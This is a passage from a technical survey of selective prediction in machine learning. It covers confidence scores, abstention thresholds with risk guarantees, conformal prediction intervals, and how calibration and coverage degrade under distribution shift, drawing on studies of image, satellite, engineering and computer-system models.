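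A better score can close only the part of this gap that comes from ranking error, the loss from answering the wrong cases. Part of the gap arises because some inputs are ambiguous, and no score could predict which answers to them will be wrong. The gap also widens when the model is too simple for the task or the data distribution shifts.

Recalibration barely reduces that error. Lowering every confidence in the table by a tenth might make the numbers more accurate, but it wouldn't change their order, so the curve would stay the same. Rabanser and Papernot tested this with three networks on CIFAR-100. Dividing the raw outputs by a constant consistently improved calibration but left the gap about the same. With many classes, this division can reorder a few predictions, but the effect is small. Combining five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because averaging their predictions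 changes how the cases are ranked.

### Where confidence scores come from

The most common confidence score is the top softmax probability. It can work even when it is badly calibrated, because it only has to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared it on ImageNet with a method that runs the network many times, randomly switching off some units, and measures how much the output varies. When the network answered 60% of the time, its error rate was 10% with the softmax score and over 20% with the other method.

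Softmax scores can fail to distinguish between very confident predictions. If the leading class's raw output is 20 units above the next in one prediction and 40 units above it in another, both softmax probabilities round to 1 in ordinary computer arithmetic, so they no longer rank one prediction above the other. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* identifies sensitivity to scale as a critical problem and proposes scores based on the raw outputs instead. One such score is the gap between the two highest raw outputs.

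An ensemble provides another kind of score. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023) averages the members' probabilities and computes the entropy of the result, −Σ p log p, which is highest when the average is spread evenly across the classes. If one network gives two classes 90% and 10% and another gives them 10% and 90%, the average is 50–50 and the entropy is 0.69. If both give 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.33. Two networks that each give 50–50 also score 0.69, so this measure does not distinguish disagreement between networks from uncertainty within each one.

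Distance scores use the features that the network computes in a late layer. A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the input to the k-th closest training example. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input is from the average of each class, relative to how much the training features vary in that direction, so the same distance counts for more where the features vary less.

A designer can also train a second, small model to predict whether the first one is right. This model, often called a probe or correctness head, may take the network's hidden features as input and learn from labelled cases. Rabanser and Papernot recommend such heads because they can reorder predictions that have the same softmax score. They also derive a test from this idea: if no such predictor can spot the model's mistakes better than the model's own confidence does, little ranking error remains. However,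 in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, a small network worked better with the softmax probabilities than with the richer last-layer features.

Most of these scores assume a fixed list of classes. A model that writes image captions has no such list, and several different captions may be equally correct. In *Leveraging Data to Say No*, Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore score each caption with a separate model that maps images and sentences into one feature space. The system abstains when the similarity between image and caption is low. They found raw similarity to be a rather weak score, partly because its typical value varies from concept to concept. They made it more reliable by averaging over similar images or captions from a reference collection and comparing the proposed caption with close alternatives.

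### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A distance score measures how unfamiliar an input is, not whether the answer is wrong. A classifier trained on photographs may correctly label a clear pencil sketch of a banana but fail on a blurred photograph similar to those in its training data.

Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish ambiguity rejection, for inputs close to the boundary between classes, from novelty rejection, for inputs far from the training data. One medical system they describe uses novelty rejection to withhold predictions for patients younger than any in its training data.

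*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* argues that one aim, reliable answers on the accepted inputs, covers both. If an input belongs to none of the model's classes, every answer is wrong, so a good predictor of errors would reject it without a separate novelty check. It would also let through the right answer for the banana sketch, which a novelty detector would block.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, work out what the ideal error score looks like. Let p_c(x) be the probability density of input x among the inputs that the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) its density among those it gets wrong. The best score is the likelihood ratio

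s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing between two hypotheses, here "the answer is right" and "the answer is wrong". Among all rules that reject the same share of right answers, the one that accepts the inputs with the highest ratios accepts the fewest wrong answers. Each region of inputs contains some right answers and some errors, so the best rule first accepts the regions with the most right answers per error.

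The ratio agrees with Chow's rule. If overall accuracy is a, the probability that the answer to x is right is a·s(x) / (a·s(x) + 1 − a), which increases with s(x). With an overall accuracy of 80%, a ratio of 1 means an 80% chance of being right, a ratio of 4 means 94%, and a ratio of ¼ means 50%. Any score that ranks inputs in the same order works equally well. The top softmax probability gives this order if it is calibrated for each input, but it rarely is.

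An ordinary distance score measures only how close an input is to the training data as a whole. Heng and Soh split the training examples into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong, and compare the input's distance to each group. In their nearest-neighbour version, an input at distance u from the right group and v from the wrong group scores log(v/u). They tested this with CLIP, a model that matches images to text labels, on ImageNet and six shifted versions of it, including sketches, renditions and corrupted photographs.

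| Score | Average area under the risk–coverage curve |
|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.098 |
| Top softmax probability | 0.084 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, right versus wrong | 0.059 |
| Gap between the two highest raw outputs | 0.057 |
| The last two combined | 0.050 |

Familiarity alone did worse than the softmax score, but comparing right with wrong cut the area by about 40%. The gap between raw outputs, which needs no stored examples, did slightly better on its own. The gains were much smaller on text. For shifted Amazon reviews, the best combination reduced the area only from 0.139 to 0.136.

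The lemma gives the best score, but a designer still has to estimate it. Heng and Soh define the two densities over all inputs, shifted or not, but estimate them from training examples. An input with u = 2 and v = 6 gets the same score as one with u = 200 and v = 600, although the second is so far from its neighbours that they provide little information about it. This seems a good reason to keep a separate novelty check to test whether the error estimate can be trusted.

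### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that gives a 2% risk on one set of labelled examples may do worse on the next, since some of the apparent success was luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method allows for this. The user chooses a target risk and a small probability δ of missing it. The method takes m labelled examples that played no part in training, ranks them by confidence and searches for the lowest safe threshold:

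1. It tries a threshold in the middle of the ranking and counts the errors among the examples above it.
2. It computes an upper bound b on the true risk. This is the error rate at which so few errors would occur with a probability of only δ/k, where k is the number of thresholds it will try.
3. If b is below the target, it moves the threshold down to answer more cases. Otherwise it moves the threshold up.
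4. It repeats this about log₂ m times, halving the remaining range each time.

Dividing δ by k corrects for the repeated attempts, since each threshold tried is another chance to get a misleadingly good result by luck. With 5,000 examples there are 13 attempts. If δ is 0.001 and the model makes no errors on 1,000 answered examples, b solves (1 − b)^1000 = 0.001/13, which gives 0.94%, too high to guarantee an error rate of 0.5%.

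With δ at 0.001, the method gave these results on separate test images:

| Dataset | Target risk | Risk on test images | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 1.5% | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2% | 1.9% | 21% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 1.6% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 4.9% | 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 4.1% | 45% |
| ImageNet | 5% | 4.7% | 49% |

The risk stayed below the target every time, but on the harder datasets the network had to leave most images unanswered to reach 2% risk. An unreliable confidence score lowers the answer rate but does not invalidate the guarantee. The guarantee requires future inputs to be independent draws from the same distribution as the labelled examples, so a threshold set on daytime photographs does not guarantee the same risk on photographs taken at night.

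Conformal prediction attaches an interval, or a set of classes, to each prediction, rather than either answering or abstaining. This interval or set is guaranteed to contain the true value with a chosen probability. To get 90% intervals from a regression model, a designer might set aside 99 labelled examples for calibration and compute the size of the model's error on each. If q is the 90th smallest error, the interval for a new prediction ŷ runs from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

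If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of ranking in the first 90. This guarantee holds for any model, however bad, because a bad model gets wide intervals. Exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption than independence, but a shift in the data violates it too.

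The coverage of a 90% prediction interval is an average over all inputs. If a system answers only when the interval is narrow, there is no guarantee that 90% of those intervals contain the truth. Some may be narrow because the model has underestimated its error.

Weighted conformal prediction relaxes the assumption that future data follow the same distribution as the calibration data. Under a covariate shift, each calibration example gets a weight equal to the density of its input in the new data divided by its density in the old, and q becomes a weighted quantile of the errors. The new input also gets a weight, and its unknown error counts as infinite. Suppose 99 calibration examples each have weight 1 and the new input has weight 20. The new input then has 20/119, or 17%, of the total weight, which exceeds the permitted error rate of 10%, so the interval becomes infinite. This amounts to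 abstaining. The guarantee still holds under the shift if the density ratio is known exactly and the relation between inputs and answers has not changed, but in real applications the ratio has to be estimated.

*When Machine Learning Isn't Sure* (Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler weight, exp(−d/τ), where d is the distance from the new input to a calibration example and τ sets how fast the weight falls. Nearby examples count most, so the interval adapts to local conditions, but these weights lack the covariate-shift guarantee. A remote input also does not automatically get a wider interval, because adding the same amount to every distance multiplies all the weights by the same factor and leaves the interval unchanged.

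### Training a model to abstain

All the methods so far can add a rule to a finished model, but a designer can also train the model and the rule together. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) describes SelectiveNet, which does this with one shared network and three outputs. The first output predicts the answer, and the second is a number between 0 and 1 used to decide whether to answer. The third predicts the answer to every training example, so that the shared network doesn't learn only from the cases it finds easy. The designer chooses a target answer rate before training.

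Deep Gamblers adds an "abstain" class and a loss function modelled on betting, in which the network can keep part of its stake instead of betting it all on the other classes. Self-adaptive training also has an abstain class, and gradually replaces the original training labels with a running average of those labels and the network's own predictions.

Early results favoured joint training. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) reports these error rates on CIFAR-10, taking the figures for the other methods from their original papers:

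| Method | Answering everything | Answering 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 6.79% | 2.89% |
| SelectiveNet | 6.79% | 2.43% |
| Deep Gamblers | 6.12% | 2.19% |
| Self-adaptive training | 6.05% | 1.93% |

Self-adaptive training and Deep Gamblers have much of their advantage over the softmax baseline before any abstention. Per 10,000 images, self-adaptive training makes 74 fewer errors than the baseline when both answer everything, and 86 fewer when both answer 90%. For Deep Gamblers the figures are 67 and 63. The two methods seem to have produced better classifiers without much improving the choice of when to abstain.

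In 2023 researchers tested the jointly trained networks by ignoring the selection output or abstain class and thresholding the ordinary classification scores instead. This improved selection at every answer rate and on every dataset they tried, with no extra computation.

The advantage of joint training has also looked weaker in wider comparisons. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) compares 18 methods. On one dataset, at a target answer rate of 90%, a plain softmax threshold had an error rate of 6.4%, compared with 7.1% for SelectiveNet and 7.3% for self-adaptive training. Using softmax scores to decide when those two networks answered lowered their error rates to 6.8% and 6.7%. Each figure is uncertain by about half a percentage point, so the differences mean little. A plain softmax threshold is the sensible place for a designer to start, particularly because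 it can be changed without retraining.

### Three computer systems, three estimators

Gohil and colleagues tested uncertainty estimates in three systems that use learned models to manage computers. The best estimator was different each time.

Gohil and colleagues first tried to predict how much memory bandwidth a planned server would need. They trained six ordinary models on part of a collection of 1.2 million data points from four types of Google server. The models' average errors were 7–9% on those types and 56–94% on a fifth. The researchers then used a Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution over its parameters and so produces a spread of predictions. It was slightly less accurate on the familiar types, with an error of 8.7%. On the fifth type its error was 48%, but its spread also rose, from 1.2 gigabytes per second on the familiar types to 15.6.

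With training data from only two server types, the spread also distinguished unseen servers that the model predicted fairly well from one that it predicted badly. The two that resembled the training data had errors of 12–13% and spreads of 1.9 and 3.4 gigabytes per second, while the dissimilar one had an error of 56% and a spread of 15. An engineer can choose a threshold and run a slow simulation whenever the spread exceeds it.

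The second system, Sinan, allocates processors to the parts of a web application. As the number of users rose beyond the range in its training data, the share of requests that missed their performance target grew from 5% to over 22%. Gohil and colleagues switched to a simple scaling rule whenever a prediction's estimated uncertainty was high. Estimating uncertainty with a Bayesian network reduced the missed targets by 4–16%, and with conformal prediction by 2–11%. They still chose conformal prediction because a Bayesian network would have had to replace Sinan's model, which they had assumed was fixed.

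In the third, a small network predicts whether a solid-state disk will respond slowly to a request, so that the system can send the request to another disk. The decision must take only a few microseconds. A Bayesian network took 238 microseconds, and conformal prediction took about 500 with 1,000 calibration examples. With only 100 examples, conformal prediction was faster but classed 99.84% of requests as uncertain. Measuring the distance to the centre of the training data took about 7 microseconds. The system flagged about 5% of requests as uncertain. Sending these to both disks and using the first reply cut the 99.9th-percentile response time by 56%.

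These results show why an engineer may need more than a ranking of image benchmark scores to choose an estimator. They don't show that each estimator is the most accurate for its kind of task. The choice in the second case was based on a design assumption, although the Bayesian network had the fewest violations of the three estimators, and the choice in the third was based on speed.

### Answering more coarsely

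A system with low confidence in an exact answer may still have high confidence in a less specific one, as with Dymond's drone, which reports flooded land without naming what lies beneath. Suppose an image classifier gives "husky" a probability of 50% and "malamute" 42%. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and declining to answer scores 0, "husky" scores −1.5 on average, so the system should not give that answer. If the less specific answer "sled dog" earns half a point when right, it scores 0.92 × 0.5 − 0.08 × 4 = 0.14 on average, which is better than declining.

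A coarse answer needs a higher probability of being right than an exact one to be worth giving, because it is less useful when right and just as harmful when wrong. Here the break-even point is 89% instead of 80%. A coarse answer therefore helps only when combining classes raises the probability enough to reach the higher threshold. This happens when the likely confusions are between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. If the candidates are "husky" and "snowplough", the only category that covers both is too broad to be useful.

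A model can also list several candidates, which does not require a ready-made category. One rule is to list every class whose probability reaches a fixed threshold, or just the top class if none does. If the probabilities are right, no other rule with the same average list length omits the right answer less often. Conformal prediction produces similar lists with a guarantee on how often they include the right answer, but it does not limit their length, and a list of 40 breeds is effectively an abstention.

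### Unequal effects on groups

Abstention can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering it for some groups of people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that as models abstained more, accuracy gaps between groups widened and accuracy for some groups fell. They saw these disparities on five image and text datasets, especially where the model relied on a misleading correlation.

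A prediction's margin is the model's confidence, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. The system answers when its confidence exceeds a threshold. For example, the margins in a majority group might follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while those in a minority group have mean −0.5 because the correlation that the model relies on points to the wrong answer for that group.

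| | Majority group | Minority group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, answering everything | 84% | 31% |
| Accuracy, answering only margins larger than 1 | 96% | 18% |
| Answer rate at that threshold | 52% | 38% |

If the minority makes up a tenth of the population, the threshold raises overall accuracy from 79% to 90%, and an evaluator who saw only that figure would call it a success. But for the minority, the threshold removes the low-confidence answers, some of which were right, and keeps the high-confidence mistakes.

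Jones and colleagues proved that, for symmetric margin distributions of a common shape, accuracy without abstention determines whether abstaining helps or hurts. When they trained models to perform about equally well on every group before abstention, selective prediction improved accuracy for all groups. *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2021) proposed training the model so that a given confidence score implies the same accuracy in every group. If 90% confidence means 90% accuracy for every group, a higher threshold can't lower any group's accuracy, but it can leave one group with far fewer answers. An evaluator therefore needs both the risk and the answer rate for each group.

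## Measured decline as inputs move away from the training data

A confidence threshold chosen on familiar data is not guaranteed to work on shifted data, so researchers have to measure how the model behaves there. They usually shift a test set in steps and record accuracy and confidence at each step.

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known test of this kind. It adds fog, snow, motion blur, pixelation and other corruptions to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity, and keeps the original labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no change in relative robustness to corruption between AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, and the later ResNet.

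*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) reports a large comparison of the accuracy and calibration of uncertainty methods for classifiers when the data shifts away from the training distribution. It found that dividing a network's raw outputs by a constant calibrates the network well on familiar data but often fails under even a moderate shift.

### Prediction intervals in engineering

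*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tests models that predict a number with a 95% prediction interval. It uses seven public datasets, shifted in ways an engineer might meet in practice.

| What the model predicts | Training data | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | Specimens up to 28 days old | Older specimens |
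| Heating load of a building | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
| Output of a power plant | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours |
| Resistance of a yacht hull | Lower speeds | Higher speeds |
| Wear in a ship's gas turbine | Up to 21 knots | 24–27 knots |
| Remaining life of a jet engine | One kind of fault | The same fault plus a new one |
| Carbon monoxide, from a cheap street sensor | March to November | December to April |

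Under hard shift, every test case in the first five datasets falls outside the training range. In the jet engine and street sensor data, the test inputs still overlap with the training inputs, but the relation between inputs and answers changes.

Lawal and colleagues also tested a milder shift, in which the two sets overlap but contain cases in different proportions. In most datasets, the chance of joining the training pool was 82% for a case one standard deviation below the shifted variable's average and 18% for a case one standard deviation above it. They tuned every method only on familiar data because an engineer would have no other data before deployment.

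The table gives interval coverage, averaged over the datasets. The last column is the average interval width under hard shift, as a share of the full range of true values.

| Method | Familiar data | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 56% |
| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 29% |
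| Network with units randomly switched off | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 31% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
| Boosted trees, mean and spread | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 15% |
| Random forest, quantiles | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 26% |
| Boosted trees, quantiles | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 25% |
| Neural network, quantiles | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 27% |
| Conformal, constant width | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 22% |
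| Conformal, quantile trees | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 31% |
| Conformal, Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% |
| Weighted conformal, quantile trees | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% of answered cases | 36% |

On familiar data, the four conformal methods' intervals contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. Under hard shift, average coverage for the 11 methods that always answer was between 40% and 75%. The true value should fall outside the constant-width conformal intervals 5% of the time, but under hard shift it did so 52% of the time.

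Lawal and colleagues detected no consistent ranking of the methods under hard shift, but a test on seven datasets can detect only large differences. The kind of shift mattered more than the method. Average interval coverage was 46% on the five datasets that required extrapolation and 81% on the two where the relation between inputs and answers changed.

The averages fell slightly under mild shift and sharply under hard shift. Three levels of severity are too few to show whether the decline between them is gradual. Lawal and colleagues used one mild shift and one cut-off per dataset, and they note that varying both would produce a severity curve.

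Coverage tended to fall more where prediction errors grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across methods and datasets. The typical error grew 1.4-fold for the power plant and jet engines but 70-fold for the yacht hulls. Yet the three methods with the smallest errors under hard shift had only 40–55% coverage, because their intervals did not widen as their errors grew. An engineer therefore can't infer from accurate predictions that the intervals around them are reliable.

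### Three ways an interval fails

Lawal and colleagues traced the failures to three mechanisms, which differ in how much warning they give.

A decision tree divides the range of an input into pieces and predicts a constant in each, so it predicts the same value for every input beyond its last split. In the heating data, two tree-based methods predicted an average of 22.8 kWh per square metre for buildings with 40% glazing, the value they had learned at 25% glazing. The true average was 25.4. The prediction interval stays fixed too, so the engineer gets no warning. Interval coverage for the tree-based methods was 2–4% here and zero on the yacht hulls. Conformal calibration couldn't fix this, because it widens the interval by an amount learned where the predictions were still accurate.

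Gaussian processes return to their prior away from the data, and their intervals widen. This gave them the highest coverage of the methods that always answer, but also the widest intervals. On the ship turbines, one version covered every true value with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of values. Lawal and colleagues call such an interval correct but useless, though it can still warn an engineer that the model has no information.

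Under hard shift, deep ensembles tended to give wider intervals where the actual errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across datasets. But the intervals were still too narrow, and their coverage was only 60%. An engineer with some labelled cases from the new conditions could perhaps correct this by multiplying all the widths by a constant. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a constant fitted on familiar data would also work.

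Tuning didn't prevent these failures. Several settings of each method were compared on held-out familiar data, and the one with the lowest score was kept. The score was the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which the true value fell outside it. Improvement on the held-out data had a rank correlation of 0.33 with improvement on familiar test data and 0.40 with improvement under mild shift, but only 0.04 with improvement under hard shift. The tuned settings beat the defaults in 59% of cases on familiar data, 58% under mild shift and 49% under hard shift.

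Tuning replaced the Gaussian process's default kernel on most datasets. For the conformal version, this lowered coverage on the ship turbine data from 100% to 54% and raised it on the heating data from 25% to 72%. Two models can agree throughout the training range and diverge outside it, so testing them only within that range can't show which will be right beyond it.

A careless split of the data can cause a similar failure without any shift. The jet engine data contain many measurements from each engine. When Lawal and colleagues calibrated on randomly chosen measurements instead of whole engines, the intervals became 10–30% narrower, and coverage on new engines fell by up to 6 percentage points. The calibration errors were too small because the model had trained on other measurements from the same engines.

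### The method that could decline

Weighted conformal prediction abstains when too few calibration examples resemble the new case. Under hard shift it abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% in the five extrapolation datasets, including every case in three of them.

The method's behaviour depends on the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each calibration example. A hundred examples of equal weight have an effective sample size of 100. If one of them has 100 times the weight of each of the others, it drops to about 4. Under mild shift, the method abstained on at most 1% of cases in the four datasets where the effective sample size was above 120, on 54% where it was 12, and on 76% where it was 7.

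A shortage of relevant examples caused these abstentions, not poor estimates of the weights. On six datasets, Lawal and colleagues could calculate the exact weights for the mild shift, and with those weights the method abstained slightly more often, on 28% of cases instead of 26%. An open problem they list is to find a method whose coverage falls gradually as the effective sample size shrinks, instead of one that switches to abstention.

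Even when the method declined most cases, its remaining answers could still be unreliable. On concrete, it answered 3% of cases, about eight per run, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value. It answered 63% of the jet engine cases with 97% coverage, and 32% of the street sensor cases with 95% coverage. Those are good results, but the method did not guarantee them, because its weights depend only on the inputs and don't account for changes in the correct answer for a given input.

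Judged by the three properties, the signal is clear and the decline is abrupt. Whether this is tolerable depends on what the engineer can do about the unanswered cases, such as take a measurement or add a safety margin.

### Satellite images under cloud

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in classifiers of satellite and aerial images. The researchers compared 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight had been trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a simple linear classifier on its features, the usual way of adapting such models. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels. The cloud covered about 20% of the pixels at level 1 and all of them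 at level 5.

These are averages over the 16 encoders and four classification datasets:

| Corruption | Accuracy, level 3 | Calibration error, level 3 | Accuracy, level 5 | Calibration error, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 34% | 0.35 | 15% | 0.50 |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 0.59 | 8% | 0.67 |
| Motion blur | 66% | 0.13 | 47% | 0.26 |

On clean images, accuracy was 84% and calibration error was 0.04. Almost every encoder became overconfident, and calibration error was largest where accuracy was lowest.

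Confidence fell, but by much less than accuracy. The expected calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, so average confidence was at least 80% on clean images and at most about 65% under the heaviest cloud, where accuracy was 15%. An operator who watched only average confidence might notice that something had changed, but would greatly underestimate the loss of accuracy.

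The best encoder on clean images may not be the best under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues compared encoder rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that keep their order in two rankings minus the share that swap. Between clean images and level 3 cloud, τ for accuracy was 0.39, so about 70% of pairs kept their order. For calibration error it was 0.07, or about 54% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. Under heavy sensor noise, even the accuracy ranking was slightly inverted, with a τ of −0.13.

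With only 16 encoders, each of these figures is quite uncertain, but agreement with the clean-image ranking fell as each of the three corruptions became more severe. Noise disrupted the rankings in much the same way in five further datasets, where the model labels every pixel. However, the calibration rankings at cloud levels 3 and 5 agreed fairly well (τ = 0.72), so a buyer who expects clouds would learn more from one cloudy test set than from a clean one.

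Encoders trained on satellite images were about as accurate and well calibrated as the other encoders on clean images, but had a larger average calibration error at every level of every corruption. With level 3 cloud corruption, the average error was 0.40, compared with 0.24 for encoders trained on ordinary photographs.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite encoders' features are too rigid. These features changed less when the image was corrupted, which may be why the linear classifier's confidence did not fall enough. This resembles feature collapse. The evidence is only a correlation, and the two groups of encoders also differ in architecture and size. One satellite encoder, Panopticon, had rigid features but was the least overconfident on images whose features had changed most.

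### Dropping the least confident tenth

Lehmann and colleagues then had each model abstain on the 10% of images on which it was least confident. The gain in accuracy shrank towards zero as severity rose, and became negative for a few encoders. They conclude that abstention based on confidence cannot avoid confident errors.

Some of that shrinkage would occur even if the confidence score ranked every wrong answer below every right one. Declining a tenth of the cases could then lift accuracy from 84% to 93% on clean images, but only from 15% to 17% under the heaviest cloud, where 85% of the answers are wrong and most of those would remain.

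The other measure, the area under the risk–coverage curve minus the area for a perfect ranking, is more informative. It rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud level 3 and 0.201 at level 5. For a random ranking at an overall accuracy of a, this excess area is −a ln a, or about 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28 at the average accuracies for these three conditions. On a scale from 0 for a perfect ranking to 1 for a random one, the confidence scores therefore went from roughly 0.3 to 0.5 and then 0.7. These figures are rough and probably a little too favourable, because accuracy varied between encoders and datasets. They suggest that confidence became much less useful for ranking predictions but kept some value.

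Lehmann and colleagues did not measure how many cloudy images would still pass a threshold set on clean ones. This answer rate would be more useful to know for a deployed system.

They tried three remedies on the classification datasets:

- They divided the raw outputs by a constant fitted on 400 clean images. At cloud level 3, this left the satellite encoders' calibration error at 0.40.
- They averaged five linear classifiers. This helped somewhat at level 3, but unevenly. For one encoder, it lowered the calibration error by 0.026 at level 3 and raised it by 0.027 at level 5. All five classifiers used the same encoder's features, so they had less room to disagree than five separately trained networks.
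- They replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process. This roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

The Gaussian process might still suit an operator who expects heavy cloud most of the time. Lehmann and colleagues did not retrain the encoders, so their results don't show whether full fine-tuning would help.

### When confidence did fall with accuracy

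Some recent image models stay much better calibrated under shift. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer networks with three older ones on ImageNet-C. As corruption severity increased, calibration error rose for the older networks, as in earlier studies, but fell for the newer ones, although their accuracy also declined. On ImageNet-V2, a set of newly collected photographs, calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

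The newer networks started out underconfident. Suppose a network is right 86% of the time on clean images but its average confidence is 77%. If a corruption lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points and confidence by 10, accuracy falls to 66% and confidence to 67%, and the gap shrinks from 9 points to 1. Confidence has still fallen only half as much as accuracy, so a more severe corruption could make the network clearly overconfident.

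Correcting a network's underconfidence on clean images removes the margin that offsets overconfidence on corrupted ones. Hekler and colleagues cut the calibration error of ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, from 0.094 to 0.016 on clean images by dividing its raw outputs by a constant. For EVA, another newer network, the same correction increased the error at the two highest levels of corruption. An engineer may therefore have to choose between accurate confidence on ordinary inputs and caution on unfamiliar ones.

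The advantage also disappeared when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on photographs of skin lesions. Calibration error then rose with the severity of the shift for all the networks, including the newer ones. The researchers attribute the earlier result to pretraining on vast numbers of similar images rather than to the networks' design.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested real shifts instead of simulated damage. They trained 420 models on eight tasks in which the test images differed from the training images in hospital, scanner, laboratory stain, camera location or class subgroup. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, regardless of calibration method. Ensembles were better calibrated than their members,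 and ensembles of fine-tuned models did best overall.

Differences in what was compared may explain why this seems to conflict with the satellite results. Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretrained networks with untrained ones and fine-tuned them for each task, while Lehmann and colleagues compared two kinds of pretraining and left the encoders fixed. The real shifts were probably also milder than a layer of cloud over the whole image.

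Roschewitz and colleagues improved the calibration of single models under shift by adding photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the calibration data. The added set was about a tenth the size of the original data, and it helped even for X-rays and tissue slides. On several datasets, however, adding the photographs worsened calibration on familiar images, probably because it lowers the model's confidence on all inputs. In ensembles, it often worsened calibration under shift as well.

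*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) presents a newer training method that also looks promising. It reports a lower calibration error than most competing methods at every level of shift on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though the method's developers ran these tests themselves. The paper also applies the method to a language model fine-tuned on easy science questions and tested on other question sets.

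### A trained gate for prediction intervals

Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, found that using an interval's width to decide when to abstain can select the wrong cases. Their network predicts an interval and a best estimate inside it, and it also has two gates. One gate learns to reject inputs whose interval is likely to miss the true value, and the other learns to reject inputs whose best estimate is likely to be far off. The system answers only if both gates accept the input.

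Rubi and Katz tested how well interval width and a gate trained on misses separate intervals that miss the truth from those that contain it. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen miss gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen hit, where 0.5 is chance. Across 18 datasets, the median was 0.79 for the gate and 0.38 for width. Wide intervals miss less often because they are wide, so rejecting them discards many correct intervals. When about 70% of cases were answered, 11.3% of the accepted intervals missed the truth under the width rule and 5.4% under the trained gates.

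Interval width predicted large errors in the best estimate, with a score of 0.72. This fits Lawal and colleagues' finding that an ensemble's intervals widen where its errors are larger. A wide interval often goes with a large error and still contains the true value.

To see how the signals respond to shift, Rubi and Katz took the input variable in each dataset that best tracked the model's errors and treated the cases with the highest fifth of its values as a shifted group. They kept the threshold at which the model answered 70% of cases overall. In the shifted group, the abstention rate rose by a median of 19 percentage points with the trained gate and 5 with the width threshold. With ensemble disagreement, it rose by 13 to 17 points. On two datasets, both the gate and the width threshold abstained less often in the supposedly shifted group.

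Rubi and Katz's test is weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because they selected the group using the model's errors and drew the data from ordinary splits, so the network had trained on similar cases. They also don't claim that the gate's advantage grows with severity. The test shows that a gate can learn to recognise a difficult region it has seen. On inputs unlike anything in training, the gate could also be wrong, because it is itself a network output.

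### Sudden failures behind a smooth average

Average accuracy can decline smoothly even when the model fails abruptly on each image. Suppose the model labels each image correctly up to some severity of damage, the image's breaking point, and wrongly beyond it. Average accuracy at severity s is then the share of images whose breaking point is above s. If the breaking points are spread evenly between 0 and 5, average accuracy falls in a straight line from 100% at severity 0 to zero at severity 5.

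The shape of the curve also depends on how the researchers space the levels. A decline that looks steep between two levels would look gentler with three more levels between them. Lehmann and colleagues adjusted the opacity of the cloud to each dataset's sensor, so the physical condition at level 3 varies between datasets.

Averaging over datasets hides even larger differences. In the tests by Lawal and colleagues, the conformal Gaussian process averaged 75% coverage under hard shift, but its coverage was 100% on concrete and 32% on yacht hulls. Across the five extrapolation datasets, the coverage of individual methods ranged from zero to 100%. The average is therefore a poor guide to the coverage an engineer can expect on one particular problem.

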